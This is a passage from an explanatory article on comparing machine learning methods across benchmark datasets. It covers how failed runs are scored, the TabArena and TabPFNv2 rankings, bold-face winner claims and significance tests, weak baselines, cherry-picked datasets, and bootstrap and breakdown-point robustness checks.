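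Dolan and Moré compared four programs on a set of control and estimation problems, with a limit of one hour per run. LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70% within four times the best time. SNOPT was fastest less often but eventually solved more than 90%. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) describes this combination of speed and success rate as the main advantage of performance profiles.

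The same idea works for classifiers if error rates replace times. With B failing on D7, B has the lowest error on four of the seven datasets and A on three. If we allow errors up to 12% higher than the best, A qualifies on all seven datasets and B on five. B can never qualify on more than six, however much we allow, because it failed on D7. The profile shows both B's four wins and its failure, so readers can decide how much each matters.

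A profile is a curve, so it doesn't rank methods unless someone picks a value of τ. It also depends on which methods are compared, because a new method that beats the best result on a dataset changes every other method's ratio there. However, Dolan and Moré show that changing the results on one problem (here, a dataset) moves a profile by at most 1/*N* at any point.

### Filling the gap with a weak baseline

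Imputation replaces the missing score with a stand-in, usually the score of a simple method on the same dataset. *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark for software that chooses and tunes models automatically, uses the score of a constant predictor, which ignores the input and predicts the class frequencies in the training data or, for numerical targets, their mean. *AMLB* describes the rule as very penalizing but fair to systems that run reliably.

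It also rejects a stronger stand-in, the random forest, which combines many decision trees. A system could in principle fall back on a random forest when its main method fails. But training one takes a long time on large datasets, so filling in its result automatically would give unreliable systems an unearned advantage. Many of the failures were also crashes after which the software could not have run anything else. The benchmark makes one exception to its rule, for an error that the developers of one system had already fixed.

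Erickson and colleagues do use a random forest with default settings in TabArena. They describe it as a fast baseline that is "sufficiently but not unreasonably weak". The two choices can be reconciled because TabArena's gaps come from limits that the models' developers state in advance, so a user whose dataset has too many rows would know to train something else from the start. In the situation *AMLB* describes, users may discover the failure only after hours of computing.

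The penalty varies between datasets. If the most common label on D7 accounts for 35% of the test cases, a constant predictor scores 35, and B's failure lowers its mean by only 0.4 points. If the constant predictor scored 50 on D1, where B gets 91, a failure there would lower B's mean by 5.9 points. Failures therefore lower the mean only slightly on datasets where every method does badly, which is reasonable if the mean is meant to measure how much accuracy a user loses.

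Developers can exploit any stand-in by declaring their model unsuitable for datasets on which it would score worse than the stand-in. This is a good reason to choose a weak one. Few serious models do worse than a constant predictor or even a default random forest, so developers would gain little by excluding datasets.

### Averaging over every compatible ranking

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) treats a missing score as a lack of information, not as a bad result. On D7, A ranks above C and B has no rank, so the complete ranking could be BAC, ABC or ACB. If all three are equally likely, B has a one-third chance of beating A and a two-thirds chance of beating C. The expected places are 4/3 for A, 2 for B and 8/3 for C.

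The same reasoning works for any number of methods. If *k* methods have results, a missing method can go into any of *k* + 1 positions: above the first, between two neighbours or below the last. Of these, *r* are above the method in place *r*, so

P(missing method beats the method in place *r*) = *r* / (*k* + 1)

Other missing methods don't change this chance. Himmi and colleagues give it as a long sum of factorials, which simplifies to the same fraction. If both methods are missing, each has an even chance of beating the other. The procedure adds these chances to the observed wins over all datasets and ranks the methods by Borda count.

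To test their method, Himmi and colleagues took four collections of language tasks and deleted some of the scores at random. They measured how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from the complete scores, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. When between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing, their method's correlation was more than 0.1 higher than that of a mean over the remaining scores. The two methods agreed on the best system in 52% of trials on one collection but in only 10% on GLUE, which had 105 systems.

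The mean can mislead when scores are missing. In an example with ten systems and four groups of tasks, 18 of the 40 scores are deleted. The system with the highest mean then has only one score left, 92.6 on sentence retrieval, where scores are high and two other systems did better. The method of Himmi and colleagues instead gives first place to the system that leads in all three groups where it has a score.

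This evidence has two weaknesses. The experiments compare a ranking method with a mean, so some of the ranking method's advantage may come from using ranks rather than from how it handles missing scores. They also delete scores at random, whereas memory failures happen mostly on large datasets.

The second weakness matters more, because this rule gives a missing method the middle place on average, which can be too high. Failing to run therefore helps methods that usually finish in the bottom half and hurts those that usually finish in the top half. In the ten-system example, a system with no scores at all finishes above at least three systems that have scores. In the invented table, B would have come last on D7, so failing there improves its average rank from 1.86 to 1.71.

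Himmi and colleagues also calculate a margin of error for the share of datasets on which one system beats another. If the two systems have been compared on *z* datasets and δ is the accepted risk of error, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2*z*)). Six datasets have results for both A and B, so at a 5% risk the margin is 0.50, and one of them would have to win all six to count as better.

### Giving incomplete rankings less weight

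Abdulrahman and Brazdil (2016), in *Effect of Incomplete Meta-dataset on Average Ranking Method*, object to giving a missing method last place because "we should not be forced to assume that some information exists". They leave the gap empty and give less weight to datasets on which few methods have results. If *n* of *n*_max methods have a result on a dataset, its weight is

(*n* − 1) / (*n*_max − 1)

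In their example, an algorithm comes fourth of six on one dataset and first of two on another. Its simple average rank would be 2.5. But a comparison with one rival gives less information than a comparison with five, so the second dataset gets a weight of 0.2 and the average rank becomes 3.5.

In the invented table, D7 has results for two of the three methods and gets a weight of one half. A's average rank becomes 1.62. B's stays at 1.67, the same as on the common datasets, because its average excludes the dataset where it failed.

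Abdulrahman and Brazdil tested the method on 53 classification algorithms and 39 datasets. They imagined a user who tries the algorithms in ranked order on a new dataset, and measured how far the best result so far fell short of the best possible, averaged over time. With complete data this loss was 1.21. When 5% of the results were missing, it rose to 2.31 for ordinary average ranks but was 0.88 for their method. Their method's loss was 1.03 when half the results were missing.

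The weights can hardly explain this improvement, because the experiment left about the same number of results on every dataset (50 of 53 in the 5% case), so all the datasets had nearly the same weight. The difference must come mainly from how the ordinary method handled gaps, which the paper doesn't describe. The figures are also clearly noisy, since deleting results at random shouldn't reduce the loss from 1.21 to 0.88.

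Their objection to last place is convincing for the problem they had in mind, where researchers skip some tests to save time, because an algorithm that nobody has tried on a dataset has not failed on it. But B did fail on D7, and leaving the cell empty discards that information.

### How TabPFNv2 can be both first and eleventh

TabPFNv2 can run on only 33 of TabArena's 51 datasets. Erickson and colleagues leave it out of their main chart, which covers all 51, and include it in a separate chart for the 33, where it beats the other models by a large margin. On the full leaderboard, they use a default random forest's results for the 18 datasets (35%) it can't run on. The table below shows where its tuned and ensembled version stands on that leaderboard.

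| Summary | TabPFNv2 | Place | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1414 | 11th | 1569 |
| Average rank | 14.9 | 11th | 8.5 |
| Improvability (lower is better) | 8.3% | Joint 6th | 6.4% |
| Normalized score | 0.476 | 3rd | 0.537 |
| Harmonic mean rank | 3.1 | 1st | 4.4 |
| Number of wins | 11 | 1st | 7 |

An Elo rating, originally devised for chess, turns wins and losses into a single number. The ratings are fitted so that the chance of X beating Y is as close as possible to

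P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_Y − *R*_X)/400))

where *R* is a method's rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. TabArena sets the default random forest's rating at 1000.

When every method is compared with every other on every dataset, methods with more total wins get higher Elo ratings. Elo therefore ranks TabArena's models in the same order as average rank, and it counts each of the 18 stand-in results as a real defeat by almost every strong model. If TabPFNv2 had only one opponent, and beat it on all 33 datasets without stand-in results but lost on the 18 with them, its rating would be only 105 points above its opponent's. TabPFNv2's published margin of error, about 25 points either way, covers chance variation in the results but not the choice of stand-in.

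The average rank has the same problem. The default random forest averages 33rd place. If it also came about 33rd on the 18 datasets where TabPFNv2 has no result, TabPFNv2 must have averaged about fifth on the 33 where it ran, well ahead of the leader's overall average of 8.5.

Counting wins ignores everything except first places. The default random forest never comes first, so the stand-in results don't change TabPFNv2's total, and a crash counts the same as second place.

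The harmonic mean rank comes close to doing the same. It is

*N* / Σ (1/rankᵢ)

so first place adds 1 to the sum, second place adds 0.5 and 33rd place adds only 0.03. TabPFNv2's 11 wins supply about two thirds of its sum, and all 18 stand-in results together supply about 3%. If each of them had been ten places lower, its average rank would have been 3.5 places worse, but its harmonic mean rank would have changed by less than 0.03.

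Erickson and colleagues include the harmonic mean rank because a model that is sometimes excellent and sometimes poor is more likely to be useful alongside others than one that is always mediocre. If B's failure in the invented table is counted as last place, A has the better average rank, but both have a harmonic mean rank of 1.4.

The other two summaries fall in between. The normalized score can't go below zero, so a stand-in result counts about the same as any other result in the bottom half. Improvability depends on how much worse the random forest's error is than the best error, which varies by dataset.

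The rating of 1414 alone doesn't show that more than a third of the results behind it belong to another model. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (Ning, Biloš and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a column showing the percentage of filled-in results for each of its 68 reference entries, 67 of which come from TabArena. The percentage is 35.29% for Mitra and the three versions of TabPFNv2, 29.41% for TabICL, and zero for all the others, including the newer models TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2.

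### Accuracy where a method runs, or usefulness everywhere

People choose different rules for failed runs because they disagree about what the table is for. Someone with a spreadsheet of 5,000 rows wants to know which model is most accurate on data of that size. For them, TabPFNv2's lead on its 33 datasets is good evidence, and its inability to handle 50,000 rows is irrelevant. Someone building a service that must handle whatever its customers upload needs to count the failures.

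Comparing methods only on the datasets they all completed is enough for the first kind of question, provided that the claim is limited to similar datasets. For the second, a substitute score is usually better than last place, because it can reflect what the user would do next. If the user would switch to a random forest, the random forest's score is the right substitute. If the failure would leave the user with nothing, a constant predictor's score is more appropriate.

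A penalty is fair only if the method caused the missing result. Ranking DTW last on InsectWingbeat, for example, might penalize it for the archive creators' decision to save time. In such cases, averaging over compatible rankings or leaving the dataset out is more defensible.

Whether a method fails also depends on the hardware and the time allowed, so a claim that it is useful across all datasets means little unless the paper states both. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets called BeyondArena, normally stops a job after five hours. It gave TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 12 hours because five were not enough on the larger datasets. It ran TabDPT only on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows, because a dataset of a million rows would have required eight million passes through the model. The missing TabDPT results reflect the researchers' budget as much as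 the model's design.

BeyondArena replaces missing results for TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT with the scores of a default random forest, as TabArena does, but *Beyond IID* also checks how much this affects its conclusions. On the 120 datasets with up to 100,000 rows, where no results are missing, pretrained models like these catch up with traditional ones on several kinds of data. On the 22 larger datasets, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 can run but fall far behind, so the weakness of these two models on large datasets is not just a product of the substituted scores.

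The pretrained models seemed weak on the full benchmark's temporal data, where a model learns from the past and predicts the future. This difference was no longer significant after the paper accounted for dataset size. The temporal datasets tend to be larger, with 57% having more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest.

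## What a bold figure claims

Authors usually print the highest value in each row of a table in bold, then count the bold cells and report that their method is best on that many datasets. In the invented table, B has four bold cells and A has three. The count is easy to check and doesn't assume that a point matters equally on every dataset. But a bold figure doesn't guarantee that the method would win on that dataset again, or that every method had the same chance to win, though readers tend to assume both.

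Yue and colleagues compare six methods on 29 UEA datasets. TS2Vec has the highest score on 12, T-Loss on eight, TS-TCC on seven, DTW on three, TST on two and TNC on one. These counts add up to 33 because four datasets have a two-way tie for first. TNC has the third-highest mean accuracy but the fewest first places, because second places don't count.

Middlehurst and colleagues list the size of each test set, so we can convert the gaps between methods into numbers of test cases. First place is tied on four of the 29 datasets, and a single test case separates first from second on another eight. On these 12 datasets, one more correct prediction by one method would have changed which cells are bold.

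### One case out of 15

The AtrialFibrillation dataset is used to predict whether an episode of irregular heartbeat will stop by itself. Bagnall and colleagues list 15 training cases and 15 test cases, in three classes. In the table by Yue and colleagues, TS-TCC scores 0.267, which is four correct predictions. TS2Vec and DTW score 0.200 (three correct), T-Loss and TNC 0.133 (two), and TST 0.067 (one). TS-TCC therefore leads TS2Vec and DTW by one test case.

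The classes are equally common, so a program that always gives the same answer gets five cases right and scores 0.333, which is better than all six methods.

When Middlehurst and colleagues ran 16 classifiers on this dataset, only CIF beat the constant answer, with seven correct. Two others tied with the constant answer and 13 did worse. DrCIF, which extends CIF, got one case right. HIVE-COTE 2.0 scored 0.2 in the new run, down from a published 0.267. That is a difference of one case, the same as the gap that put TS-TCC first.

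Middlehurst and colleagues recommend a core set of 66 datasets for routine comparisons, and it still includes AtrialFibrillation. But they dropped SelfRegulationSCP2, a set of brain recordings, because its original description included a warning that it might contain no information useful for classification. In the table by Yue and colleagues, TS2Vec has the highest score on that dataset, 0.578. The dataset has two classes, and the best of six methods guessing at random would score at least that high about one time in eight.

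### Why the best of several looks better than it is

Suppose six methods guess at random on AtrialFibrillation. Each can expect five correct answers out of 15. If *X* is the number that one method gets right, the chance that the best of *m* independent methods gets at most *x* right is

P(best ≤ *x*) = P(*X* ≤ *x*)^*m*

One guesser gets at most six right with probability 0.797, so the probability that all six guessers do is 0.797⁶, or 0.26. On average, the best of the six gets 7.3 right, an accuracy of 49%, although each has a true accuracy of 33%.

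*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) uses the same formula to show how a contest could seem to produce a program that predicts coin flips. A given program has a 0.02% chance of predicting at least 18 of 20 flips correctly, but with 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. Møllersen and Holsbø distinguish the highest observed score from the best classifier's expected performance on new data. The highest score overestimates that performance even if nobody has overfitted the test set, so the winner usually scores lower when tested again.

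Larger test sets reduce the problem. If six methods each have a true accuracy of 75% and make independent errors, the highest score will average about 80.5% on 100 test cases and 75.5% on 10,000. Real methods tend to fail on the same cases, which also reduces the problem. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the highest score would average 78.9% on the 100 cases.

The order of the methods may also be more reliable than their scores. Møllersen and Holsbø cite a study in which accuracy fell by around 10% on newly built test sets for two large image benchmarks, but the best methods kept their order.

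Counts of bold cells are inflated in the same way. If six methods were equally likely to come first on each of 29 datasets, each would average about five first places, but the method with the most would average between seven and eight. T-Loss's eight and TS-TCC's seven are therefore unremarkable. TS2Vec's 12 are harder to explain by luck. Even if a shared first place counts as half, the chance that at least one of six equally good methods would do as well is about 3%.

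A method can also get more bold figures by having more than one column. The full UCR table by Yue and colleagues has three columns for TS2Vec, each for a different training batch size, and one for each of the five other methods. If all eight columns were equally good, some version of TS2Vec would come first on three eighths of the datasets, compared with a sixth if it had one column. The main comparison uses only the version with the highest mean (0.830, against 0.824 and 0.827 for the other two).

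### Other rules for bold type

Authors can bold methods that score close to the highest value as well as the highest itself. The table below compares several rules for doing this in a row of six methods, assuming that their scores have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The second column gives the chance that at least one method is not bolded when all six are equally good, and the third gives the expected number of such rows in a table of 29 rows. The last column gives the chance that a method is bolded when its true score is two standard errors below that of its only serious rival.

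| What is bold | Equal method misses out | Rows out of 29 | Worse method gets the bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value only | 100% | 29 | 8% |
| Within one standard error of the best | 98% | 28 | 24% |
| Not significantly worse than the best at 0.05 | 37% | 11 | 71% |
| The same, corrected for all 15 pairs in the row | 5% | 1.5 | 92% |
| 95% interval overlaps that of the best | 6% | 2 | 91% |

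No rule does well in both respects, because a more generous rule is fairer to equal methods but also bolds more inferior ones. With 100 test cases and accuracies near 75%, two standard errors are almost nine percentage points, so the inferior method in the last column is much worse.

Bold can mark every method that is **not significantly worse** than the best one. If each method has one trained model, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the test cases that exactly one of the two methods got right and measures whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would. To be significantly better at the 0.05 level, a method needs at least six such cases in its favour, even if none favour the other method. TS-TCC got only four AtrialFibrillation cases right, so it can't be significantly better than any other method, and all six methods would be bold.

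The 37% in the table is much higher than 5% because the best method is chosen after seeing the scores, so any of the 15 pairs could produce the false alarm. Correcting for this within each row brings the rate down to 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm across 29 independent rows would still be 77%. Correcting for the whole table would make even more cells bold.

If bold marks every method not significantly worse than the best, and the test uses repeated training runs, noisy methods have an advantage. Suppose three methods average 80, 79 and 77 over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. In a t-test, the second is significantly worse than the first (p = 0.01) but the third is not, so 77 is bold and 79 is not. Doing fewer runs can also make more methods bold.

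When a table bolds only statistically significant wins, counting bold cells is a poor way to compare methods across datasets, because it discards the many small, consistent wins that Demšar considered good evidence. A test across datasets, such as the Wilcoxon test, uses those wins.

**Within one standard error.** This rule bolds every method that scores within one standard error of the best. It is simple, and people often use a version of it to choose a simpler model that is nearly as good as the best one. But one standard error is a narrow margin when both scores are noisy. If two methods were equally good, one of them would still go unbolded 48% of the time. Which methods are bolded also depends on whether the standard error describes variation across training runs or across test cases.

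Two 95% confidence intervals can overlap even though the difference between the methods is significant. Scores of 76 and 79, each with a standard error of 1, have intervals of roughly 74 to 78 and 77 to 81, but the p-value for the difference is 0.03. If both methods used the same test cases, the estimate of the difference is probably more precise. In a row of six methods, treating overlapping intervals as ties happens to be about as strict as a test properly corrected for multiple comparisons, but it is much too strict when there are only two methods.

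**Ties after rounding.** Some authors round the scores and bold every method with the highest rounded score. This involves no statistical test and uses the same margin for a test set of 15 cases as for one of 25,000. If two methods both have a true accuracy of 75%, rounding to whole percentages makes them tie about 60% of the time on 10,000 test cases but only 6% or 7% of the time on 100, where ties would be most appropriate. Rounding can also separate scores that are almost identical, such as 74.4 and 74.6.

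Leaving out bold prevents the formatting from misleading readers, but it makes a long table harder to read, and readers can still pick out the highest values themselves. A paper can also still report in its text that its method won on 12 datasets.

A corrected test seems the most defensible choice for a row that people will read on its own. Most of the row may end up bold, but that would accurately reflect what 15 test cases can show. Bolding only the highest value is acceptable if the paper presents it as a reading aid and bases no claims on it.

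### Outperformance claims in medical imaging

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examines how often a claim to be best might be due to chance. It covers 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference, of which 126 classify images and 221 segment them, outlining structures such as organs or tumours. More than 80% of the papers printed the best result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test to support their conclusions.

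The median lead of the best method over the second best was 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in both classification and segmentation papers. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

For each paper with enough information, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the top method was really no better than the runner-up. For classification, this depends on how many images only one of the two methods got right:

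*x*₁ = *n*(*p*_A − *p*_AB) and *x*₂ = *n*(*p*_B − *p*_AB)

Here *n* is the number of test images, *p*_A and *p*_B are the two accuracies, and *p*_AB is the share of images that both methods got right. They started from a prior that favours neither method, drew many pairs of possible true accuracies consistent with these counts, and recorded how often A was no better than B.

For example, suppose A scores 81% and B 80% on 500 images, and both are right on the same 67%. Then A alone is right on 70 images and B alone on 65, and the probability that A is no better is 33%. With the same percentages, it would take about 7,300 images to lower that probability to 5%.

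This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. The segmentation papers exceeded these thresholds less often, despite their smaller test sets, because every pixel gives some information about performance, whereas a classifier is either right or wrong about the whole image.

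A paper with a 6% chance of being wrong counts towards the 86%, so the figure doesn't mean that 86% of the claims are false. As a rough estimate from the two thresholds, 19% to 38% of the classification claims and 9% to 23% of the segmentation claims should be false if the model is right.

The estimates cover only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers, because the rest didn't report the necessary figures. Papers also rarely report how often two methods are right on the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues took a typical value of 67% from their tests of five architectures on 12 tasks, and adjusted it where a paper's accuracies ruled it out. Higher and lower values left their overall conclusions unchanged, but the assumption can matter a lot for a single paper. If the two methods in the example were both right on 79% of the images, A alone would be right on ten images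 and B alone on five, and the probability would fall from 33% to 11%. A new method that only slightly modifies its rival may well be right on the same images that often.

Other omissions probably make the estimates too optimistic. The formula assumes the top two methods were chosen in advance, although the leader is the best of several. It also doesn't account for differences between training runs, or for the possibility that the authors tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

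### Rivals with scores that are too low

Unequal tuning is an old complaint. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019), a half-humorous guide, lists comparing a tuned method with untuned rivals and leaving out simple baselines among its tricks. A small handicap can greatly change the number of bold cells. If running B badly had lowered its score by two points on every dataset in the invented table, B would lose all four of its one-point wins, and A would have seven bold cells instead of three.

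Sometimes the scores being compared may come from different test sets. On DuckDuckGeese, a UEA dataset of bird calls, TS2Vec leads T-Loss by 0.680 to 0.650 in the table by Yue and colleagues. Bagnall and colleagues reported 40 test cases for this dataset in 2018, but the version that Middlehurst and colleagues describe has 50. A score of 0.680 is possible with 50 cases (34 correct) but not with 40, and 0.650 is possible with 40 cases (26 correct) but not with 50. Unless one of the scores is an average of several runs, the two methods had different test sets. The test set of ERing also changed, from 30 cases to 270, which may be related to the suspicious scores of 0.133 that later papers copied.

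Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, measured how common weak baselines are in graph learning research. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, then checked whether a significantly better score for the same method had already been published when each paper came out. This was true of at least one method in 67.1% of the papers analysed. Of the individual results that could be compared, 16.8% were significantly below an earlier published value.

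Some of the shortfalls were large. Ritzert calculated how much of a method's distance from the best known result would disappear if its printed score were replaced with the better published one:

|printed score − better published score| / |printed score − best known result|

In 38.5% of the cases with a better published score, that score closed at least half the distance. On Peptides-struct, a dataset of protein fragments, the original benchmark paper reported a far too low score for a simple graph network that later matched the best known result. A separate study found that such low scores had exaggerated the improvement from newer transformer models.

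The 67.1% figure needs some caution because it includes any paper with at least one low result, and papers with more baselines are more likely to have one. If each result had an independent 16.8% chance of being low, a paper with six results would have a 67% chance of being included.

Ritzert's tests are also rough. They assume four runs when the number is unknown, which is cautious if the real number was higher. They count any difference as significant if neither paper gives a standard deviation. The analysis matches methods by name, although two networks with the same name can differ in important details. It may also combine results from different evaluation protocols, despite checks meant to prevent this.

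Ritzert also does not correct for multiple comparisons, which matters because each result is compared with everything published earlier for that method. If five papers have already run a baseline properly and a sixth runs it equally well, a 5% test with normally distributed errors will still find the sixth result significantly below at least one of the others about 9% of the time. Popular baselines have far more than five earlier results, so some of the 16.8% is probably due to chance.

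There is also an error in the other direction, because the extraction must have missed some better scores. In a check on ten papers, it was correct on 99% of the results it recorded but found only 64% of those it should have. Rates were lower on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, which suggests that baselines are low partly because authors don't know what others have achieved.

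On some datasets, the missing comparison is with a very simple method. Cornell is a small graph of linked web pages. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on it, the best published score for a plain neural network that ignores the links is higher than that of every other kind of method in the paper. As on AtrialFibrillation, the bold figure can mark the best of a group of methods that all score lower than a simpler one.

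## How far a ranking depends on the choice of datasets

Because benchmark datasets are not a random sample and developers tune their methods on them, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues treat p-values as descriptions of the benchmark only. One reply is that resampling the datasets is useful even if they don't represent a larger population. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) calculates 95% intervals for forecasting models to show how its conclusions would vary "under alternative benchmark compositions". If a small change in the mix of datasets removes a lead, the lead is fragile whatever the datasets represent. But a lead that survives isn't necessarily sound, because the whole collection may favour one method.

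### Redrawing the list of datasets

The bootstrap over datasets works as follows for A and B in the invented table.

1. Draw seven datasets at random from the seven in the table, putting each one back after drawing it. Some datasets will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate a summary, such as A's lead in mean score, on the new list. Always keep A's and B's scores on the same dataset together.
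3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval.

Drawing seven times with replacement from the seven datasets gives only 823,543 equally likely lists, so we can count them all. A has the higher mean on 81% of them and B on 19%. B can lead only on the 34% of lists that omit D5. The 95% bootstrap interval for A's lead runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points. It is narrower than the t-test interval (−2.3 to 5.2) because the bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty with so few datasets.

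The result also depends on how we summarize performance. If we count wins instead of averaging scores, B is ahead on 65% of the same lists.

Shchur and colleagues applied the bootstrap to 21 models and 100 forecasting tasks. Chronos-2 had an average win rate of 91%, compared with 83% for TiRex and 80% for TimesFM-2.5. The bootstrap intervals clearly separate Chronos-2 from the other models, but they don't show whether TiRex or TimesFM-2.5 is better.

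All the redrawn lists come from the same 100 tasks, so they can't reveal a bias in how the benchmark's creators chose those tasks. On 42 of them, models can use extra information that changes over time, such as prices and promotions. Of the nine pretrained models, only Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS accept it. On those 42 tasks, Chronos-2 reduces error relative to a simple baseline by an average of 47.0% with the extra information and 40.9% without it. Removing the information would lower its average reduction over the whole benchmark from 47.3% to about 44.8%, and its lead over TiRex from 4.7 points to 2.2. Including such tasks is reasonable because real forecasters often have this information, but several of the people who chose to include them also developed Chronos-2.

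### Choosing datasets that suit a method

Dau and colleagues picked 20 datasets to make their silly truncation method look good. On those datasets, a sign test would give a p-value of about two in a million, and the method would come out ahead in every bootstrap list. Neither calculation would show that the datasets were picked after seeing the results, and readers usually can't tell either. Dau and colleagues quote a paper that used 48 "small-scale" datasets out of the 85 then in the archive, and say there is no way to determine whether the 48 were cherry-picked.

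Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on a pool of common benchmark datasets and looked for the subset on which each method ranked highest. With three datasets, seven methods could come first and 12 could reach the top three. With four datasets, six methods could come first and ten could reach the top three. With six datasets, ten methods could still reach the top three. TCN, a convolutional network, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets but could come first on a well-chosen set of six.

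These figures describe the worst case, in which an author tries every subset and reports the most flattering one. Four datasets chosen honestly would mislead readers less often. But papers in this field typically use three to six datasets, so readers can rarely rule out that the selection favors one method by chance. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three lowers the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

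Rankings can also depend on the datasets even when nobody picks them to favour a method. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) averaged the scores of about 55 language models over subsets of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners. They also compared 32 image models on the 19 tasks of VTAB, which tests learned representations on photographs, specialist images such as satellite pictures, and questions about the layout of a scene. Each of these three categories had a different winner.

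Developers can also overfit to the datasets by adjusting their methods after seeing how earlier ones scored on the test sets. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies that found less of this overfitting than theory allows, on rebuilt test sets and in machine learning competitions. Those findings are reassuring about new cases from a familiar dataset, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar datasets.

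### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest share of datasets that one would have to remove to end a method's lead:

breakdown point = (smallest number of datasets whose removal ends the lead) / *N*

We can calculate the breakdown point of a lead in mean score by removing the dataset where the leader is furthest ahead, then the next, until the leader's total is no longer higher. In the invented table, A and B tie once D5 is removed, so the breakdown point of A's lead is 1/7, or 0.14. To put B ahead, we would also have to remove D6 or D7. A's lead over C can't be overturned this way, because A beats C on every dataset.

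Dehghani and colleagues give a real example from Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs. They leave out each of four tasks in turn, and in two of the four cases a different model comes first.

Unlike the bootstrap, the breakdown point describes the most damaging change to a benchmark, not a typical one.

### Ten leaderboards

Oh used the breakdown point and two other diagnostics to test how well leaderboards support claims that one model is better than another. For each pair of models, the one with the better mean score counts as the winner. The comparison is fragile if the winner fails any of three tests:

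- **Effect size:** The mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, known as Cohen's *d*, must be above 0.2.
- **Win rate:** The winner must do better on more than 60% of the datasets.
- **Breakdown point:** It must be above 0.2.

Oh applied the tests to every pair of the top 20 models on each leaderboard, or of all 14 models for forecasting. The table below gives the percentage of pairs that failed each test and the percentage with a significant Wilcoxon result. Three of the ten leaderboards are parts of TabArena, and two apply different error measures to the same TSFM-Bench forecasts.

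| Leaderboard | Datasets | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | Any of the three | Wilcoxon p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23 | 34 | 35 | 39 | 75 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22 | 39 | 36 | 44 | 49 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 46 | 9 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 42 | 64 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22 | 34 | 47 | 54 | 36 |
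| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28 | 38 | 59 | 61 | 44 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44 | 42 | 52 | 59 | 7 |
| TabArena, numerical targets | 13 | 3 | 47 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 29 | 46 | 57 | 62 | 58 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 65 |

Counting a pair as fragile if it fails any of three tests increases the total only modestly. On average, the combined rate is 4.5 points higher than the highest rate for any single test, and the largest increase is 11 points, on Open ASR. The tests overlap because they all use the same set of differences. On HELM MMLU, 39% of pairs fail at least one test, whereas 67% would if the tests were independent.

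The threshold for the breakdown point matters more. If there are many datasets and the differences follow a bell curve, a breakdown point of 0.2 corresponds to an effect size of 0.35, and a win rate of 60% to an effect size of 0.25. The breakdown test is therefore the strictest of the three, and it has the highest failure rate on eight of the ten leaderboards. Oh takes the 0.2 from robust statistics, where it refers to how much bad data an estimator can tolerate, whereas here it refers to how many good datasets can be removed before a ranking changes.

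The effect size doesn't measure whether an improvement is large enough to matter, either, since a tiny but steady lead gives an enormous *d*.

The fragility rate also depends on how many models Oh includes. On HELM MMLU it falls from 53% among the top ten models to 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60, because a longer list contains more pairs that are far apart. The top ten is the most relevant group for claims about the state of the art, but even there most pairs don't include the leader.

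### When the mean causes the fragility

On TSFM-Bench, replacing absolute error with squared error raises the fragility rate from 62% to 75%, although the forecasts are the same. An error ten times as large becomes a hundred times as large when squared, so a few datasets can dominate the mean. The share of pairs with a significant Wilcoxon result also rises, from 58% to 65%. The models therefore still differ fairly consistently, but averaging the squared errors summarizes those differences poorly.

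The problem is even clearer for TabArena's numerical targets, where the average effect size is 0.28 and barely varies between pairs of models. If one dataset accounted for all of the difference between two models, the effect size would be 1/√*N*, which is also 0.28 for 13 datasets. A single dataset with large units therefore probably determines the result of most of these comparisons. TabArena avoids this problem by ranking models by Elo, so the 58% fragility rate applies to a summary that its leaderboard doesn't use.

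### What eight datasets can show

Passing Oh's tests isn't strong evidence when there are few datasets. On Open ASR, which has eight datasets, 54% of the pairs pass all three tests, but only 9% have a significant Wilcoxon result. On HELM MMLU, which has 57 subjects, 61% pass and 75% have a significant Wilcoxon result.

With eight datasets, a win rate above 60% means winning on at least five. If two methods are equally good, a given one has a 36% chance of doing that by luck. The sign test is stricter and requires a win on all eight. A method that truly wins on three quarters of datasets would pass it only 10% of the time, so eight datasets are usually too few to detect anything but an overwhelming advantage.

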